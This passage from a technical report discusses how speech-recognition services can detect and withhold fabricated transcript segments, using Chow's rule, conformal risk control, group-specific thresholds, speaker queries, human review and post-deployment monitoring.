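Chow's rule compares *p* with a fixed threshold, so *p* has to be a calibrated probability. If the threshold is 0.02 and 4% of the passages scored at 0.01 are invented, the rule publishes every passage with that score, at twice the expected cost of reviewing them. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that the rule needs exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice.

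The scores don't have to be accurate everywhere. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, it only matters which side of the threshold the probability falls on. With a threshold of 0.02, probabilities of 0.30 and 0.90 lead to the same decision, but scores around 0.02 must be accurate, and errors are rare there. A developer who checked 1,000 passages that scored 0.02 and found 20 inventions would know only that the true rate was probably between about 1.1% and 2.9%.

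Alternatively, the developer can tune the threshold directly by trying many values on labelled recordings and keeping the one with the lowest total penalty for misses and reviews. For this, the scores only need to rank passages well. If the software halved every score, the best threshold would also halve, and the system would withhold the same passages.

Tuning also works for operators who can't quantify the harm an error does but have a target error rate, or a review team that can check 200 segments a day. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that the best strategy in each of these cases is to withhold the outputs whose expected error is above some threshold. This only requires a score that ranks the inputs correctly by risk, so the review team should get the 200 segments ranked riskiest each day.

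A tuned threshold applies only to the recogniser and kind of recording it was tuned on. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, ran nine recognisers on 90 English recordings and found the threshold that best detected wrong words in each transcript. The average best threshold ranged from 0.55 for AssemblyAI to 0.94 for Google. For Whisper it was 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.22 between recordings. Even at these thresholds, which they chose using the correct transcripts, roughly half of the flagged words were right and about half of the wrong words were not flagged.

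### Conformal risk control

A threshold that just meets a target on the labelled recordings may miss it on new ones, partly because the developer picked it for doing well on those recordings. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced, adds a margin for this. For transcription it would work as follows:

1. Collect *n* recordings from the service and label the transcripts that contain fabrication.
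2. At each candidate threshold, count the fabricated transcripts that the system would still output. Call this *k*.
3. Choose the least strict threshold at which (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) is no higher than the target.

The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next recording as a failure. With 10,000 labelled segments and a target of 0.1%, the threshold can let through at most nine fabrications. With fewer than 999 segments, no threshold can meet the target, so the system would have to withhold everything.

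The method guarantees at most a 0.1% chance that the system will output a fabricated transcript for the next recording. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that this probability is an average over both the new recording and the choice of calibration recordings, so an unlucky calibration set can still give a threshold that is too lax. When Angelopoulos and colleagues tried the method on medical images with a target of 10%, the error averaged 9.87% over 1,000 random splits, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. The error therefore probably exceeded 10% on several hundred splits.

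The method assumes that the calibration recordings and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. In practice, they need to come from the same mix of speakers, rooms and microphones and be transcribed by the same version of the recogniser, so a guarantee based on recordings from quiet consulting rooms does not extend to recordings made in an ambulance.

#### Controlling errors in the published text

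The basic guarantee applies across all recordings, including those the system withholds. Readers are more affected by selective risk, the error rate in the text they see. Selective risk can rise as the threshold gets stricter if the system withholds good transcripts and keeps bad ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that their method can fail badly for measures that behave this way.

*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2026) calibrates only on the accepted inputs. Selecting inputs normally disturbs exchangeability, so the exact version of the method includes the new input when setting the acceptance threshold. The threshold must therefore be recalculated for every input.

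*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) starts at the strictest threshold and lowers it step by step. At each step it calculates an upper limit on the error rate among the kept outputs, and it stops when that limit exceeds the target. The operator can then be, say, 90% confident that the published text meets the target.

When a service has a low target error rate, the number of kept outputs it needs depends heavily on the formula for the upper limit. Kotte's simplest formula adds √(ln(2/δ) / (2*m*)) to the observed error rate, where *m* is the number of kept outputs and δ is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. For a 0.1% target at 90% confidence, this formula would require about 1.5 million error-free outputs, compared with about 2,300 for the exact binomial limit in Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control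 for Selective Prediction in Language Models*.

Kotte tested three such formulas on language models that extracted names, filled in data fields and answered questions. The formulas certified a threshold in only 51, 72 and 80 of 716 configurations. None of the certified thresholds missed its target in the main run, while uncertified thresholds did in 7.5% to 12.5% of settings. The tests did not include speech, but the mathematics doesn't depend on the type of output.

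The certified rate does depend on the labels. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) points out that several methods of this kind take their labels from a reference or an automatic judge and treat them as correct. Waldendorf and colleagues' automatic rule, for example, missed more than half of the fabrications. If it missed the same share in the kept transcripts, a certified rate of 0.1% would correspond to a true rate of about 0.22%.

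### How much a system has to withhold

Before calibrating anything, an operator can calculate whether a target is realistic. Kotte gives the smallest share of outputs that any method must withhold when the error rate is above the target:

minimum abstention = (base risk − target) / (maximum loss − target)

Base risk is the average loss with nothing withheld, and maximum loss is the worst possible score for one output, usually 1. The formula describes a perfect detector, which withholds only the worst outputs. If it withholds a share *a* of all outputs, the remaining loss is base risk − *a* × maximum loss, which must be at most target × (1 − *a*). Solving for *a* gives the formula.

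In Kotte's example, a language model with 72 billion parameters extracts names from news text with a base risk of 0.24. Reducing this to 0.10 requires withholding at least 15.6% of the outputs (0.14 / 0.90). A model with 3 billion parameters has a base risk of 0.42, so reaching the same target requires withholding at least 35.6%.

The table applies the same reasoning to transcription, with 1% of segments fabricated and a target of 0.1%.

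| System | Segments withheld | Fabricated share of what remains |
|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0% | 1% |
| Perfect detector | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Detector that catches 82.2% at a 5% false alarm rate | 5.8% | 0.19% |
| Same detector, half as many fabrications to begin with | 5.4% | 0.09% |

The realistic detector withholds more than six times as much output as the perfect one and still leaves almost twice the permitted rate of fabrications. To meet the target at the same false alarm rate, it would have to catch about 91% of fabrications. It would be easier to meet the target by preventing half of them, perhaps with a voice detector that removes silence before transcription, provided that the fabrication detector works as well on the rest.

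The target matters as much as the detector. *IntroConformal* (2026) applied risk control to models that generate text from images and found that stricter targets led to more abstention. An operator who can't accept the lost text needs a better recogniser or a looser target, because changing the threshold can't reduce abstention below the minimum that the recogniser and target require.

### Checks by group

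A service that withholds 5% of segments overall might withhold 3% of the segments from nine-tenths of its speakers and 23% of those from the remaining tenth. Missed fabrications can be just as unevenly distributed among speakers, since nearly all of those that Mei and colleagues confirmed were in transcripts of speakers with aphasia.

A stricter threshold can widen such gaps. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports cases in which average accuracy rose as a system withheld more output, while accuracy for the worst-served group fell. This can happen when a model assigns high confidence to its errors on one group. The problem was largely absent in models that were about equally accurate across groups before withholding anything, which is a good reason to improve recognition for the worst-served speakers first.

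Sometimes only the calibration is wrong. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 studies, describes speaker-verification software whose calibration worsened sharply for under-represented accents, although its scores still separated speakers well. Using a separate calibration map for each accent could correct this.

Calibrating scores separately for each group can't fix a score that doesn't separate correct output from errors. *Beyond Global Metrics* (2025) examined a detector of voice disorders that rated most healthy older speakers as more like a disordered voice than a healthy one. Separate calibration for each group moved most scores close to neutral, correctly reflecting the detector's uncertainty, but didn't make it better at telling healthy voices from disordered ones. In a transcription service, similarly calibrated scores would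 send nearly all of a group's speech to review.

Lin and colleagues also cite a proof that if fabrication is more common in one group, no imperfect score can be calibrated within every group and also have equal miss and false alarm rates across groups at every threshold. An operator who applies Chow's rule with calibrated scores treats a 3% risk of fabrication the same in every group, but will usually withhold more output from the group with more fabrication.

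#### A threshold for each group

Salem and colleagues tested group thresholds on language models answering multiple-choice questions. With a single threshold, the error rate exceeded the permitted limit in up to 47% of trials after the mix of question groups changed. Their method sets a separate threshold for each group, with smaller groups nested inside larger ones. If a small group has no certified threshold, or its threshold rejects the input, the system tries the larger group's threshold. To keep the overall confidence level, the method divides the permitted chance of failure among all the groups.

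On one benchmark, two of the three models had no violations in 500 trials, but the share of questions they answered was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with a single threshold. On a harder benchmark, one of these two models declined every question.

Group thresholds also need far more labelled speech. With five groups, a 0.1% target and 90% confidence overall, each group would need about 3,900 kept segments without an error. Few services could collect that many for speakers with a rare speech disorder. A person may have to review all the transcripts for such a group, or the operator may have to accept a weaker guarantee and tell users about it.

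Just measuring rejections and misses by group takes less data. *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* (2024) introduced Fair-Speech, a collection of recordings labelled with speakers' age, gender, ethnicity, and geographic and linguistic background. Operators can also group recordings by microphone and noise level without asking speakers about themselves.

### Leaving a gap or asking the speaker

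Leaving a gap in the transcript is the way to handle rejected output that takes the least effort, whether the generator writes the gap or later software inserts it. The software should keep the matching audio so that someone can return to it. If a voice detector finds no speech, the software can delete the text without marking a gap.

In a live conversation, the system can ask the speaker about words it may have transcribed wrongly. In October 2026, Parashar and colleagues published a system that does this. Its error detector groups suspicious words into short spans, and the system asks the speaker what they said between the word before the span and the word after it. The recogniser transcribes the reply, and a language model uses it to revise only that span.

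The decision to interrupt resembles Chow's rule. Each interruption has a cost, as does each repeated word, and the system weighs these against the number of errors it expects a repetition to fix. Parashar and colleagues measured the total burden as

interruptions per minute + 0.05 × repeated words per minute

The system was tested on meetings and dinner parties recorded with distant microphones. The replies were simulated, using either synthetic speech or a recording of the same words from a microphone close to the speaker.

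| Recordings | Word error rate before | Burden per minute | Errors removed, synthetic replies | Errors removed, close-microphone replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 30% | 6 | 23% | 16% |
| Dinner parties | 64% | 7 | 18% | 13% |

For comparison, a language model that corrected the transcript from the recogniser's five best alternatives, without any questions, removed 6% and 5% of the errors.

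Asking questions helps, but the burden is very high. Each question covered at most six words, so a burden of 6 means about one interruption every 12 seconds, which people in a meeting would not tolerate. At a burden of about 2, asking only matches the correction that needs no questions. Asking seems better suited to a few important details, such as a drug dose, than to general accuracy.

Real speakers may also paraphrase or correct only part of the span, which would make the revision harder. Parashar and colleagues warn that the language model can insert words nobody said, so a deployed system should mark its corrections. They also expect that speakers with under-represented accents may face more interruptions, but they have not measured this. If the recogniser invented a passage, the person asked to repeat it may have said nothing, and the system needs to accept that answer.

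### Sending the passage to a person

Human review works for both live and archived speech, but reviewers miss errors too. In Kuhn and colleagues' user study, 36 people corrected German transcripts while the recording played once. They removed 47% of the errors with no highlighting, 48% when the software underlined about 4% of the words as doubtful, and 45% when it underlined 13% to 21%. The differences were not significant. With the sparser underlining, participants were more likely to change the underlined words, but about half of those words were correct, and many errors were not underlined.

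Groups of reviewers miss many errors as well. In *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025), groups editing a live transcript together reduced the word error rate from 9.3% to 6.2%, a reduction of one third. Thirty-one participants called the work stressful or demanding.

Chow's rule needs an adjustment for imperfect reviewers. If a reviewer catches a share *q* of the inventions, a review prevents only *p* × *q* × E of the expected harm, and the threshold becomes

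*p* > R / (*q* × E)

With *q* = 0.5 and the earlier costs, the threshold rises from 0.02 to 0.04. A reviewer who can replay a short flagged passage would probably catch more than half of the errors, so operators should measure *q* for their own review process.

#### What uncertainty displays do to checking

Marking doubtful words may also change how people treat the unmarked ones. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, each with a language model's answer. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding whether to agree. One group saw no uncertainty information, while the others saw it for the whole answer, for each step of the reasoning, or for each word, with less certain words in darker red.

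The word-level display raised agreement with the model from 67.4% to 73.0%. People agreed more often with both right and wrong answers, and their accuracy did not improve (64.8%, compared with 65.7% without a display). The step-level display didn't raise agreement significantly, but it reduced checking. Participants searched the web on 24.7% of questions instead of 34.2% and followed fewer links.

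This may be because readers take an unmarked word as confirmed. That would be dangerous with fabricated text, because a display based on token probabilities might leave most of the mixing bowl sentence unmarked. The experiment can't show whether this explanation is right, because the displays also differed in how they estimated or presented uncertainty, and participants judged medical answers without audio.

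For transcripts, it seems safer to flag whole passages and have reviewers hear the recording before they see the text, so that fluent but invented text doesn't influence what they hear. Operators should test this by planting known fabrications among the passages and counting how many the reviewers catch.

### Monitoring after a change

A new recogniser, microphone or group of users can make a threshold invalid without causing any visible fault. Kotte calibrated thresholds on one text dataset and applied them to another, and the published output missed the target in 14 of 16 cases. A rule that adjusted the threshold after each observed result did no better on these abrupt changes. When the data changed gradually, the rule reduced failures from 15 of 25 configurations to one.

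A monitor that had the correct answer for every input, including those whose outputs were withheld, met the target in all 16 cases by abstaining whenever it could not certify the output. Kotte proves that no procedure can guarantee meeting the target under arbitrary change if it learns only about the outputs it published. An operator who checks only published transcripts can't tell whether the threshold has started to reject good ones or could safely be relaxed. Listeners therefore have to check some withheld transcripts too.

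Small random samples cannot reliably detect rare fabrications. If 0.1% of published segments are fabricated, a sample of 1,000 contains none 37% of the time, and still 14% of the time if the rate doubles. The operator should also keep a fixed set of difficult recordings with known transcripts, such as silence, music, long pauses and passages that have caused fabrication before, and test the model on it before and after every change. Commercial services can update a model without changing its name, so regular scheduled tests are worth running too.

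Operators can measure the rejection rate without labels, and it can reveal a change within hours. If a service that normally withholds 5.8% of its segments withholds 8% of the next 10,000, the increase is very unlikely to be due to chance. A steady rate does not rule out a problem, because a new model may assign higher confidence to invented text, which then passes the old threshold. The operator should also compare the rate by group, since a change in equipment can affect speakers differently. Telephone codecs, which compress speech for transmission, degrade women's voices more than men's, according to research that Lin and colleagues cite.
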